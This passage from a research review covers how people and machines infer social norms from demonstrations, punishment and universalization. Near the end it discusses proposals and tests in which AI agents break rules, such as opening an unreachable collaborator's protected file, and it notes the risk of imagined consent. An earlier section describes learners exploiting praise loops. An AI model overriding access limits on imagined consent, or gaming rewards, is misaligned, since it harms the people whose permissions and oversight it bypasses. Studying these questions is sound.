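The learner in the maze knew what the robot wanted, but Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred desires and constraints together from 20 paths across a small grid. Half the paths came from a simulated walker that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks, and neither could enter water. Over 50 repetitions, the method had a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.96, although it marked some dry cells as forbidden because neither walker had visited them.

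Allowing for two kinds of walker instead of one raised precision by only 0.01, so this test gives little support to the idea that modelling different desires improves the inferred constraint. The method classifies a cell as forbidden only if nobody ever enters it, so a single violation would prevent it from detecting a norm. This makes it unsuitable for most human norms.

An inferred constraint can also depend on how the demonstrators move. Suppose everyone crossing the lobby is pushing a heavy cart that takes three steps to stop. They have to turn well before the patch, so a learner that sees only them will infer a forbidden area larger than the patch. If the learner is on foot, it will keep further away than it needs to. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, found that inferred constraints approximate the set of states from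 which failure is already unavoidable, rather than the failure states themselves. Qadri and colleagues suggest watching demonstrators who move in different ways and forbidding only what all the resulting constraints forbid.

Some designers may prefer a learner that forbids too much. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that treats behaviour as unsafe unless it is a mixture of behaviours that demonstrators have shown. The method doesn't require knowing what the demonstrators wanted. Kim and colleagues object that such a learner can only repeat what was demonstrated and may do very badly on a new task.

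### Overlapping rules

A cleaner who obeys a norm to clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent dirty also obeys a norm to clean it when it is more than 40 per cent dirty. When only the first norm was real, the learner tended to infer both. This error comes from an approximation. The 68 candidate norms could form about 3 × 10²⁰ different sets, too many to check, so the learner updated the probability of each norm as if it were the only one.

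Suppose each of the two cleaning rules starts with a probability of 5 per cent. The learner sees a cleaner clean the river three times when it is 45 per cent dirty. Each cleaning is ten times as likely if either rule holds. Updating the rules separately gives each a probability of 98 per cent. A learner that considered them together would give a 99 per cent probability that at least one held, but only 51 per cent to each, because either rule is enough to explain the cleaning, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

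The difference grows with better evidence. If the cleaner next cleans the river at 35 per cent, the joint learner raises the probability of the 30 per cent rule to 91 per cent and lowers that of the 40 per cent rule to 13 per cent. The learner that updates each rule separately still gives the 40 per cent rule a probability of 98 per cent, because that rule neither predicted the cleaning nor ruled it out. Explaining away would also have helped with the rule against moving beside a dirty river, because the duty to clean the river already accounts for the cleaning.

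Some of these false beliefs do no harm. An agent that already cleans the river at 30 per cent loses nothing by also believing that it must clean at 40. The precision of 0.32 therefore makes the learner look worse than it would be in practice. False norms that go beyond the real ones do cause harm, because an agent that wrongly thinks certain apples are off limits will not eat them.

Joint inference is now possible even with a large number of rule sets. *Language and Experience* (2025) describes a learner that infers the rules of simple video games with more than 10²⁰ possible rule sets, about as many as in the apple world. Like the goal learner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, it keeps a weighted collection of guesses, but each guess is a complete set of rules. It uses a language model to propose rules that match other players' advice. Social norms are harder to test than game rules, though, because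 an agent may notice nothing when it breaks a norm, whereas a player who touches a deadly object dies.

### Forgotten duties

Oldenburg and Tan also tested whether norms would persist after the agents who knew them died. They gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer in the same role, who initially gave every norm a probability of 5 per cent. A prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations faded, and agents did not pass them on reliably even when they lived for 600 steps.

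Obligations were harder to learn partly because each applied to only one role, held by just two of the six agents. A new cleaner could learn a cleaner's duties from only one other agent, while any agent could demonstrate the prohibition.

The way agents handled uncertainty made this worse. Every ten steps, they randomly chose a new set of norms to follow, with the chance of choosing each norm equal to their confidence in it, rather than waiting until they were 95 per cent sure. To fulfil a duty that takes 20 steps, an agent has to choose it twice in a row. An agent that is 80 per cent sure of the duty does so 64 per cent of the time, and one that is 50 per cent sure does so only 25 per cent of the time. An agent that chooses the duty the first time but not the second abandons the task halfway and goes back to gathering apples.

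Other agents then misread this behavior because the likelihood assumes that everyone already knows the norms for certain. They count an abandoned duty as evidence that there is no duty, when the agent may only have been unsure. Forgetting therefore results from two simplifications: the random choice of norms and the assumption that others are certain.

People can also lose complicated norms, but they have a way of protecting them. Yu and Thompson (2026), in *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms*, taught 1,348 participants procedures for choosing parking spots in pairs. Each pair saved money if they chose different spots of the same colour and paid a high price if they both chose the same spot. In one procedure, partners took turns getting the cheaper spot.

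When partners had learned different procedures and could not talk, they often simplified or lost them. Some of the simpler versions dropped the turn-taking, so that one person always got the better deal. When partners had one chance to talk halfway through, they mostly preserved the complicated procedures. Coordinating with a partner is different from learning a duty by watching, so the comparison is loose. But the simulated agents could not ask what another agent was trying to do, and their forgetting may be due as much to that as to Bayesian learning.

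### Norms that emerge from nothing

In their last experiment, Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together with no experienced agents. The learners agreed on norms anyway. Some of these norms were useful, such as a duty for egalitarians to clean the river, but many served no purpose. In 6 of the 13 runs, for example, the learners came to believe that they must not move while facing east.

The prior is partly responsible. It gives each norm a probability of only 5 per cent, but with 68 independent candidates, the expected number of norms is 3.4 and the probability of at least one is 97 per cent. It also makes a pointless norm as probable as a useful one. At the start, each agent therefore tries out about three arbitrary norms at a time. The other agents assume that it knows the norms, so they become slightly more confident in the ones it follows and follow them more often, which gives everyone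 more evidence for them.

Oldenburg and Tan also blame the agents' built-in reluctance to break norms, which keeps a useless norm going once agents believe in it. They expect better norms from agents that think more strategically about which ones to follow. Real communities have pointless norms too, and the researchers cite work suggesting that such norms can help stabilise the rest of a community's rules, so the experiment is a plausible model of how customs start. The same process is a fault in machines meant to learn what people want, because machines that learn from one another could become confident in a norm that no person holds.

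Li, Petruchik and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare*, tried to prevent this in a simulated clinic for patients with vertigo. They used a similar learner, which also updated each norm separately. They suspected that groups of agents were reinforcing one another's beliefs, so they had the agents test norms in practice every 100 steps and adjust their beliefs according to the results. They also smoothed the updates so that beliefs could not change suddenly.

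The agents had to find two real clinic protocols among eight candidates. After 5,000 steps, 20 agents on average assigned probabilities of 0.87 and 0.80 to the two real protocols, and they gave none of the other six a high probability. However, the simulation rewarded agents for following the real protocols and penalised them for violations. Agents could therefore find out whether a norm was real by testing it, which they could not do by watching others. In the lobby, by contrast, a newcomer who walks across the patch learns something only if somebody reacts.

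## What people infer from punishment and teaching

A newcomer who walks across the patch in the lobby may get a frown from the receptionist. The frown is a sanction, a visible response that marks an act as approved or disapproved. It is unpleasant, so the newcomer has a reason to go round next time, or to cross when the receptionist isn't looking. It is also a message about what the receptionist thinks is allowed, and a newcomer who takes it that way may stay off the patch even when the desk is empty.

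People mostly intend praise and penalties to communicate what the learner should do. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, treats them only as gains and losses of reward.

### The praise loop

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a dog called Fido, whose owner wants him to walk along a garden path and into the house. She gives him a biscuit for every step in the right direction. If Fido takes a biscuit to mean "that was right", he learns the route. If he only wants biscuits, he learns to step back and forth, because each step back lets him earn another biscuit.

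Suppose a biscuit is worth 1, a step back earns nothing, and the session ends when Fido goes in, which also earns one biscuit. With a discount factor of 0.9, going in from the last tile is worth 1. Stepping back and forward for ever is worth

0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + … = 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9²) ≈ 4.74

The owner can break the loop by making the house worth more than 4.74, by giving a scolding worse than −0.71 for each step back, or by giving nothing until Fido goes in. A short-sighted dog, with a discount factor below about 0.62, would go in anyway. Engineers have also used a low discount factor as a fix, but a learner that ignores later rewards can't use what it has learned to plan ahead.

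A learner that treats feedback as a message uses Bayes' rule to infer which lesson the teacher intends. Suppose the lesson is either "go into the house" or "pace up and down the path", and the owner rewards 90% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones. A biscuit for a step forward fits both lessons, but getting no biscuit for a step back is nine times as likely if the lesson is to go into the house. So the second dog infers from the missing biscuit that stepping back was a mistake, whereas the first dog treated it as a step with no penalty.

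### How people teach

Ho and colleagues tested which kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 virtual dogs each make one move on a grid of nine tiles, with a path along two sides and a garden in the remaining corner. They responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). They also judged whether a dog would prefer certain mixtures, such as two scoldings followed by three praises, to no feedback at all. Thirty-six of them gave feedback that created at least one loop of moves whose combined feedback, by their own judgements, a dog would prefer to none. In a follow-up with 80 people, it made no difference whether the scale offered only physical rewards and punishments or only words.

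People may start with generous praise and withdraw it once the dog has learned. In the second experiment, participants taught one dog that the researchers had programmed to improve, and they did give smaller rewards over time. After two perfect days, a long loop through the garden still earned the dog 0.67 on average. After seven, it earned 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. But people still rewarded the correct steps along the path, so shorter loops could have remained rewarding.

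The third set of experiments used programs that actually learned from the feedback. Each of its three versions had 180 participants, who each taught one learner for ten simulated days. Two of the six learning programs treated feedback as a message, and people taught these to go into the house. The four reward-maximising programs learned to stay on the path, but often paced along it instead of going in. People kept praising learners even when the learners exploited the praise. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

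A simulated teacher that gave a large reward for arriving and mild punishments for wrong moves succeeded with all six reward-maximising programs. People's way of teaching failed, and it tended to fail worse with learners that were better at maximising reward. In the first version, for instance, learners that planned ahead did worse than learners that only formed habits. More computing power would not fix this mismatch, because a stronger optimiser finds the loop sooner.

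A learner that reads feedback as a message still needs a correct model of how the teacher behaves. In the first experiment, 15 of the 39 teachers broadly rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 rewarded any step that landed on the path, even in the wrong direction, apparently to signal that the path was allowed. A learner that assumed the first style would misread the second. Because the experiments used virtual learners, they show how people teach but not how children or dogs interpret the teaching. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a message to be as effective as a harmful one.

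### What a punishment reveals about the punisher

How much a punishment reveals about an act depends on the punisher's motives. If a manager takes away an employee's pass for bringing a bicycle into the lift, observers may infer that bicycles are forbidden, or that the manager dislikes the employee. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) models how observers judge the act and the punisher at the same time, which earlier models had treated as separate questions.

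The model is inverse planning applied to the person who punishes. The observer assumes that an authority chooses among possible responses, including doing nothing, according to the value

bias × effect on the target + justice × proportionality + selfishness × gain to the authority

where fitted constants scale the last two terms. Bias is negative if the authority wants to hurt the target and positive if it wants to protect them. Proportionality is highest when the harm done to the target matches the wrongness of the act. The observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and infers the three motives and the wrongness of the act together.

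A simpler version shows how the beliefs affect one another. A fair manager punishes 90% of wrong acts and 10% of harmless ones. A manager with a grudge punishes 60% of acts, whether wrong or harmless. The table gives four observers' beliefs before any punishment, after one punishment, and after four punishments for the same act.

| Observer's starting view | Probability that the act is wrong | Probability that the manager is fair |
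|---|---|---|
| Trusts the manager, unsure about the act | 50 → 85 → 98% | 90 → 88 → 96% |
| Distrusts the manager, unsure about the act | 50 → 53 → 61% | 10 → 8 → 22% |
| Thinks the act wrong, unsure about the manager | 90 → 95 → 98% | 50 → 58 → 82% |
| Thinks the act harmless, unsure about the manager | 10 → 19 → 40% | 50 → 23 → 34% |

The first observer learns a rule from one punishment, while the second learns almost nothing from it. The last two start with the same opinion of the manager and see the same events, but reach very different conclusions. None of them reasons incorrectly. A machine that treats every punishment as a correct label is an extreme case of the first observer, because it could never infer that the manager was unfair.

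Radkani and colleagues tested their model on US adults with stories about invented societies, in which an authority catches someone doing something such as "daxing" and can punish harshly, mildly or not at all. In the first three studies (358, 535 and 361 people), participants rated how wrong the act was and what motivated the authority on seven-point scales, before and after learning of each possible response.

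When participants believed that the authority cared about justice, punishment made the act seem 1.3 points more wrong than doing nothing did. The effect was about half as large when the authority did not particularly care about justice. Punishing an act that participants already thought wrong made the authority seem 2.2 points more concerned with justice than doing nothing did. Punishing a harmless act made the authority seem about 1.5 points less concerned. Participants also learned more about the act when the response was out of character, such as when an ally of the target punished or a competitor did nothing.

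The researchers fitted the model to the first study and used it unchanged to predict how beliefs would shift in the next two. The predictions correlated with the average shifts at 0.87 for wrongness, 0.77 for concern with justice, 0.90 for bias and 0.65 for selfishness. For separate regressions based only on the harm to the target, the correlations were 0.70, 0.45, 0.81 and 0.21, respectively. The model's correlation was lowest for selfishness because participants thought unjust punishers were selfish even when the model did not predict this.

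### When the same punishment divides its observers

The fourth study followed three groups of just over 50 people as an authority harshly punished daxing on four consecutive days. One group initially thought daxing was wrong. A second was unsure but trusted the authority. After the four punishments, the two groups' average ratings of how wrong daxing was differed by only 0.05 points.

The third group started out believing that daxing was harmless. After the same four punishments, it still differed from the first group by 2.0 points on whether daxing was wrong. Both groups had also started out unsure of the authority's motives, but they ended 1.7 points apart on whether it cared about justice.

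The studies used invented places where nobody had anything at stake, and they measured opinions rather than behaviour. They also did not test children, who would have to learn most of their norms by inferring them from punishment if the account is right. Punishment did not make people surer that the punished act was right in any of the studies, although real punishments sometimes do. The model could predict this effect only if it included an extra hypothesis, that observers think the authority might want to suppress good behaviour.

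MIT's *Learning from punishment* (2025) quotes Saxe's advice to make a punishment look proportionate and motivated by care for the person punished. An authority that follows this advice, whether just or unjust, chooses its actions for what an inverse planner will infer from them, as the animators of the helpful robot did.

### Why pointless rules can be informative

Research on simulated societies has mostly examined how sanctions keep a group's rules going, rather than what people infer from them. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) starts with "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Its example is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers, smoke every part of an arrow and keep their arrows warm. They also carry far more arrows than they need. On nine foraging trips,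 they took 402 and used 9.

A machine that inferred the purpose of arrow-making from this behaviour might keep the steps that make an arrow fly well and drop the rest as wasted effort, which would break the rules. The evidence for these rules is that the Awá mock the one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then asked why groups have such rules. In their model, members stay in a group only while enough of the others punish violations. In each interaction, someone may break a rule in front of a bystander, who may or may not be a punisher. When the rule is important, the potential victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. When the rule is silly, the victim gains and loses nothing, but everyone still sees whether the bystander is a punisher.

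Silly rules therefore let members check, with little at stake, whether enforcement still works. Suppose a member doesn't know what share of the group punishes and starts with an estimate of 50 per cent. If all the rules are important, the member will have seen one bystander by the end of the first important interaction. If that bystander isn't a punisher, the estimate falls to 33 per cent and leaving looks sensible. If nine rules in ten are silly, the member will have seen about ten bystanders by then. If eight of them are punishers, the estimate rises to 75 per cent.

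In simulations with 100 agents per group, groups with many silly rules survived false alarms about enforcement better. They also broke up faster when enforcement really had collapsed, which is an advantage because membership was no longer worth having. But this worked only when punishers lost very little payoff by showing that they would punish. When they lost 0.02 per interaction, the groups with the most silly rules soon fell apart. In those groups, 19 rules in 20 were silly, so a punisher lost 0.02 about 20 times for every important interaction, or 0.4 in total.

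### The poisonous berry

In that model, agents know the rules and only need to learn who enforces them. *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021) used agents that knew nothing at the start and learned everything from reward. Eight agents at a time gathered berries of 24 colours, and each berry gave a reward of 4. One colour was poisonous, but the poison acted only after 100 steps, when it cut the reward from later berries to 1. The delay made it hard for an agent to tell which berry had poisoned it.

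In some runs the poisonous berry was taboo. When an agent ate one, the others immediately saw it change colour, but it could not see its own mark. Any agent could zap another with a "punishing beam", which reduced the target's reward by 35. The punisher gained 15 for zapping a marked agent and lost 20 for zapping an unmarked one.

Without the taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With it, they first learned to punish marked agents and then, once punishment came promptly, to stop eating the poisonous berry. A second taboo, on a harmless berry, made them better at avoiding the poison because it gave them more practice at punishing. However, the second taboo raised the group's total reward only in the middle stages of learning.

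This is reinforcement in Ho and colleagues' first sense. The agents don't infer what a punishment means, and they don't distinguish a taboo on a harmless berry from a taboo on a deadly one. That works here because the designers chose the taboos and made the environment mark every violation immediately and correctly. The designers also rewarded agents for punishing. In Radkani and colleagues' third study, people judged authorities who gained from punishing to be more selfish, so human observers might learn less about berries from such punishments and more about the punishers.

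In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) did not specify in advance which norms the agents should learn. The agents could see every sanction in the society and used them to train a classifier that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. They also had a built-in motive to punish whatever the group punishes. Norms emerged, and the researchers studied when they benefited the group. A motive to punish what others punish can entrench harmful norms as well as useful ones.

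### A sanction that doesn't explain itself

More recent work has made the sanctions less informative. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) places a language model in a group of others that discuss difficult exam questions. The group has an arbitrary hidden norm, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". When the newcomer breaks it, the others reply only "No response." and withhold their reasoning. The newcomer has to recognize this reply as a penalty and work out what it was for, whereas NormGym visibly marks violators.

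A learner can infer much less from silence than from a reply. If a learner knew all 48 norms used in the study, thought each equally likely, and sent a message that complied with five of them, a reply would narrow the possibilities to those five, while silence would leave 43.

Newcomers that only kept a record of past discussions mostly failed to follow the norm, even when they ran on Claude Sonnet. Adding a component that inferred the norm or edited their messages to match the group's helped a lot, though unevenly. The researchers then gave the other members personal habits that nobody enforced, such as inserting a particular symbol. The newcomers copied those too, and the ones that followed the norm best copied the most. Components that compared accepted messages with refused ones reduced the copying but did not stop it.

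Copying everything is reasonable when it has no downside, since it gets the newcomer an answer. Wynn and colleagues ran a better test, in which copying did have a downside. They limited messages to 200 words and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomers should have dropped the sonnets, but their accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, by more than half with the best-performing model, Gemma 4 31B. Preschool children, by contrast, copy pointless actions less when copying has a downside, according to earlier experiments that Wynn and colleagues cite.

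The newcomer could have used two test messages to work out which of the four behaviours was the norm and which three were habits. The first message would leave out two behaviours, and the second would leave out one of the two that could still be the norm. To do this, the newcomer would have to treat silence as evidence about a cause and be willing to risk a refusal. The newcomer was a small model, with four billion parameters, and the researchers tested only one kind of task, so the result may not hold for stronger models.

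### Sanctions among people

Even this group is easier to learn from than an office, because its members refuse every message that breaks the norm and answer every message that follows it. People in an office let most violations pass. They may respond to a violation days later, after the offender has done many other things, by taking a cooler tone or not inviting the offender to something. They also sometimes snap at someone who has done nothing wrong.

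Each of these habits weakens the evidence. In the berry world, an agent that sees another eat a berry without changing colour could conclude at once that the berry is allowed. In the lobby, the receptionist might frown at one crossing in ten if there were a rule and, because of occasional bad moods, at one in fifty if there were none. A frown then favours a rule by only 5 to 1, and a newcomer who starts at even odds needs 35 crossings without a frown to be 95 per cent sure that there is no rule. If the receptionist frowns only at contractors, an employee could cross for years and learn nothing about whether contractors may cross.

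The newcomer also has to know how often people here react to violations. Metanorms, the informal rules about how to enforce norms, vary substantially between societies, according to *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*. If the newcomer comes from a place where half of all violations draw a frown, and crosses the patch five times without a reaction, they will put the chance of a rule at 3 per cent. If they knew that people here react to only one violation in ten, they would put it at 40 per cent.

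## Judging cases that no learned rule covers

A newcomer who has learned not to cross the patch in the lobby may see somebody collapse on the far side of it. No colleague has mentioned this case, but almost anyone would run across. A learner that treats the rule as a penalty of 4 would cross too, if it valued the person's life at more than 4. But it would also cross for anything else it valued that much, such as catching a lift when it was late, and few people would accept that excuse. A list of rules, however well learned, does not explain how people distinguish good reasons for breaking a rule from merely strong ones, or how they judge acts that no rule covers.

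### What if everyone felt free to?

People often explain why something is wrong by asking what would happen if everybody did it. One person's vote almost never changes a national election, for example, yet many people feel obliged to vote. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, modelled this reasoning, which they call universalization, in four steps:

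1. Count the people who would do the act if they felt free to. Call this number n.
2. Estimate how well things would go for everyone affected if all n of them did it, written U(n).
3. Compare that with how well things would go if nobody did it, U(0).
4. Turn the difference into a probability of judging the act acceptable.

The last step uses a formula of the same family as Boltzmann rationality:

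probability of "acceptable" = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(s × (U(0) − U(n)) + b))

where s is how much the difference matters and b is a general leaning towards permitting or prohibiting.

The words "felt free to" are essential. If everyone became a dentist, society would collapse, but becoming a dentist is not wrong, because most people who feel free to do it don't want to.

In the main example, holidaymakers fish in a lake, a powerful new hook comes on sale, and John wants to use it. Suppose the fish can survive up to seven people using the hook, and that U is 0 if they survive and −1 if they die out. With s at 3 and b at −1.5, the probability of judging John's hook acceptable is 0.82 if three people would like to use one and 0.18 if ten would. These probabilities stay the same even if John is the only person who will actually use the hook.

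This separates universalization from ordinary reasoning about outcomes, which would permit the hook in both cases because one hook harms nobody. A pessimist might assume that everyone who wants the hook will eventually use it. John's hook would then matter most when the number of users was close to the limit, and hardly at all when so many people wanted one that the fish would die out anyway.

Levine and colleagues told about 600 adults that none of the other 19 holidaymakers would use the hook. When the others had no interest in it, 76 per cent of participants found it acceptable for John to use it. When all 19 wanted to use it but held back to protect the fish, only 44 per cent found his use of it acceptable.

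Participants might instead have inferred a norm from the 19 people who were holding back. In every version of a second experiment, the others wanted to use the hook but kept to traditional methods, and only the lake differed. When more than five hooks would destroy the fish, 51 per cent of participants accepted John using the hook, compared with 93 per cent when no number of hooks would do any harm. In a third experiment, John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died, but participants still judged him more harshly when many others wanted the oil, so they were considering everybody's welfare and not only whether John's own plan would still work.

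These averages hide large differences between people. When 350 adults judged whether using the hook was acceptable for several numbers of interested people, 55 per cent always found it acceptable and 18 per cent never did. The other 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly where the number passed the lake's limit. The researchers had also excluded between a third and a half of the participants in these experiments for failing questions about the story, because they needed people who accepted that nobody else would use the hook. The percentages may therefore not hold for people in general.

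Children aged 4 to 11 heard similar stories, such as one about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. They were more likely to say taking the stone was okay if no other child wanted one. But the evidence is weak. Of the 180 children who judged both versions, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed their answer in the predicted direction and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

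Universalization also gives the person a new rule to reuse, such as "don't use the hook". But first the person has to decide which permission to imagine everyone having. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the permission could be for anyone to use it, for anyone to use it on 17 July, or for anyone named John to use it. Almost any act passes the test under a narrow enough description. Levine and colleagues leave open how people choose the description. The size principle would favour the narrowest one, so here too people need a prior against overly narrow descriptions.

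### Rules as substitutes for negotiation

Contractualism is the view in moral philosophy that what is right depends on what the people affected would agree to under suitable conditions. Levine, Chater and colleagues use it in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024) to explain how people make moral judgements. Negotiating every decision with everyone affected would take far too long, so people approximate the agreement in ways that take less time and effort. "Resource-rational" means that they put in more effort only when the better answer is worth it.

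People can save effort in reaching an agreement by choosing terms that settle many cases at once, such as a rule about actions or a weight for each person's welfare, like the weights in Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulated society. They can also save effort on the negotiation itself, by imagining it or reusing the result of an earlier one. On this account, following a rule and adding up consequences are both shortcuts to an agreement, and universalization is a way of imagining what rule everyone could accept.

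The agreement people would reach does not always produce the most total benefit. Suppose two people divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would have no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard approach from bargaining theory, maximises the product of the two people's gains. It gives them five tokens each, worth $5 and $10, for a product of 50 and a total of $15.

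If a rule substitutes for an agreement, breaking it should be acceptable when the person it protects would consent. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of taking some coffee from a colleague's desk. This may be fine if the colleague would agree, perhaps because they expect to need some of yours one day.

The theory also predicts when people will look beyond a rule. *Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) varied the stakes in two dilemmas and found that people used a more effortful method more often when the stakes were higher. The evidence that language models did the same was mixed. Such tests matter because a theory with so many shortcuts could explain almost any judgement if researchers could choose the shortcut afterwards.

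### When people accept queue-jumping

Queues have a simple rule with many exceptions. Most people would let a customer who has dropped a spoon go to the front for a clean one, but not a customer who wants to buy another drink, even if both requests took equally long. Awad and colleagues asked 301 people about 25 such cases at a deli, an airport and a bathroom. People disagreed about many cases, and the rule "you may skip the queue if you don't want its main service" could not account for the pattern of their answers.

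For each case, participants also rated how cutting in would affect the people in the queue, the person doing it, and everyone if all people in that situation did it. The last rating correlated most strongly with whether they accepted the act. However, the same people gave both answers, so some may have predicted a good outcome because they already approved of the act.

*Flexibility in Moral Cognition* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2022) avoided this problem by asking separate groups, and used situations that nobody could have learned a rule about. Participants watched short videos of a game in which eight characters queued for water. On some maps, the only source was a well or a narrow access point, so the queue gave everyone a fair turn. On others, there was enough room for everyone to fetch water without queueing. The table shows how often 58 participants accepted a character leaving the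 queue to go straight to the water.

| Who left the queue | Queue not needed | Queue needed |
|---|---|---|
| One character | 89% | 28% |
| Three or four | 97% | 57% |
| All eight | 95% | 72% |

People therefore applied the rule mainly where it served a purpose. But universalization alone can't explain why approval rose as more characters left, since the answer to "what if everyone felt free to do that?" is the same in every row. People's judgments also seem to depend on what others actually do.

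Participants might also have worried that one character leaving could start a rush. In a second experiment, the other characters had to commit to a strategy in advance, and the total time to collect the water was the same in every video. Participants accepted leaving the queue in 72 per cent of cases where the queue was not needed and 20 per cent where it was. In a third experiment, one group judged whether leaving was acceptable on 13 maps, and another rated how things would go if everyone felt free to leave. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.84.

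*When it is not out of line to get out of line* (Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) replaced those ratings with a simulation. On each of 39 maps, all eight characters planned the shortest route to the water, treating the others as obstacles and replanning after every step. The researchers compared the result with an orderly queue. They combined this comparison with four measures of what happened when only one character left the queue, such as the change in total waiting time and how many places others lost.

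The combined model's predictions correlated at 0.89 with the average judgements of 49 people. The correlation fell to 0.84 without the simulated free-for-all and to 0.83 without the measure of lost places. The researchers fitted and evaluated the models on the same maps, so these figures probably overstate how well the models would predict judgements about new maps. However, the combined model also performed best on a measure of fit that penalises extra variables. When participants were analysed individually, universalization predicted the judgements of 64 per cent of them.

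One map shows why the extra measure is useful. A narrow path led to a well that two characters could use at a time, and one character slipped in behind the first two. This slightly harmed some of the others but raised total welfare and equality. Participants still thought slipping in was wrong, and in the simulation everyone was worse off when they all rushed to the well.

The simulation only roughly matches what people imagine. Its characters cannot anticipate where others will go, so they block one another more than people would. Participants' predictions of how well a free-for-all would go on the same map also depended on how the one queue-jumper had fared. *How do People Universalize?* describes further simulations that vary how far ahead the characters plan and how much they reason about one another.

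### People with nothing to bargain with

Bargaining solutions give more to people who would do better without an agreement. Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree, but if they don't, one gets $40 and the other gets nothing. The Nash solution gives the first person $70 and the second $30. If the first person could get the full $100 alone, the second would receive nothing. Levine, Chater and colleagues acknowledge that many people think those with little or no bargaining power are still owed basic rights.

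Lloyd's commentary, *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, makes a related objection. The theory cannot easily explain people's moral judgements about animals and future generations, because neither group can offer anything in return for good treatment or withhold anything if treated badly. A defender could imagine someone bargaining on their behalf, but would then have to explain why people give them a representative at all. That reason, rather than the bargain, would explain most of the moral judgement. Lloyd also argues that theories based on rules or consequences can explain more than Levine and colleagues allow.

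Another commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), questions whether people follow rules mainly to save effort. It argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use. Someone with plenty of time to think may still refuse to break a promise, and may think it wrong in itself to reconsider. If so, the theory doesn't capture the authority of rules when it treats them as stored results.

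In *Delegation to legitimate authority as a resource rational mechanism*, Radkani and Saxe accept the general approach but add another shortcut, letting a legitimate representative decide. An employee may follow the office manager's decision without imagining any negotiation, as long as they think she has the right to make it. This fits Radkani and Saxe's earlier finding, with Tenenbaum, that people learn more from punishment by an authority they trust.

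In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, Levine and colleagues accept that the commentaries clarify the theory's limits, and they revise it in response. The original article had already stated that the theory does not cover every part of moral psychology. That is a reasonable defence of a psychological theory, which can still be right about queues and shared lakes. The limit is more worrying if a machine is to use the theory as its moral standard, because the machine would need some other reason to protect those who cannot bargain.

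### A proposal for AI systems

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems choose between following a rule, simulating a negotiation and consulting actual people. The system should pick the method with the highest expected value of

(product of everyone's gains from the resulting decision) − (cost of the method)

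Suppose a method's score is the product of two people's benefits minus the effort of using the method, which is 0.1 for applying a rule and 2 for simulating a negotiation. In an ordinary case, both methods lead to a decision that benefits each person by 2, so the rule scores 3.9 and the negotiation scores 2. In an unusual case, following the rule benefits nobody and breaking it benefits each person by 3, so the rule scores −0.1 and the negotiation scores 7. The formula makes sense only for decisions that leave nobody worse off, since two losses of 3 also multiply to 9. The system must also guess which kind of case it faces before it simulates the negotiation.

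The researchers tested the idea by prompting four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face. In one, the agent could open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody could reach. In the 120 easy cases, breaking the rule brought a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone. In the 120 hard ones, it benefited everyone involved.

All the models were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard ones, they used little computation but had low accuracy when told to reason from rules. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect but used the most computation. When told to choose a method based on how unusual and important the case was, their results fell in between. The gain seemed largest for o4-mini, the smallest model.

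This is evidence that prompts can change how much effort a model uses, but weak evidence that the resulting decisions are good. The researchers used the contractualist standard to write the correct answers, so a high score means agreement with that theory. The correct answer in every hard case was also to break a rule, so the test provides little evidence about a practical danger: an agent may imagine consent that the absent collaborator would never have given. Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine note that one use of rules is to stop people from treating themselves as exceptions.

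Even so, an agent often has to consider a rule's purpose just to follow it sensibly. Levine, Franklin and colleagues give the example of a sign that reads "emergency vehicles only". Given its purpose, the sign may allow an ordinary car carrying medical staff to an emergency but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend.

### What a value learner would need to know

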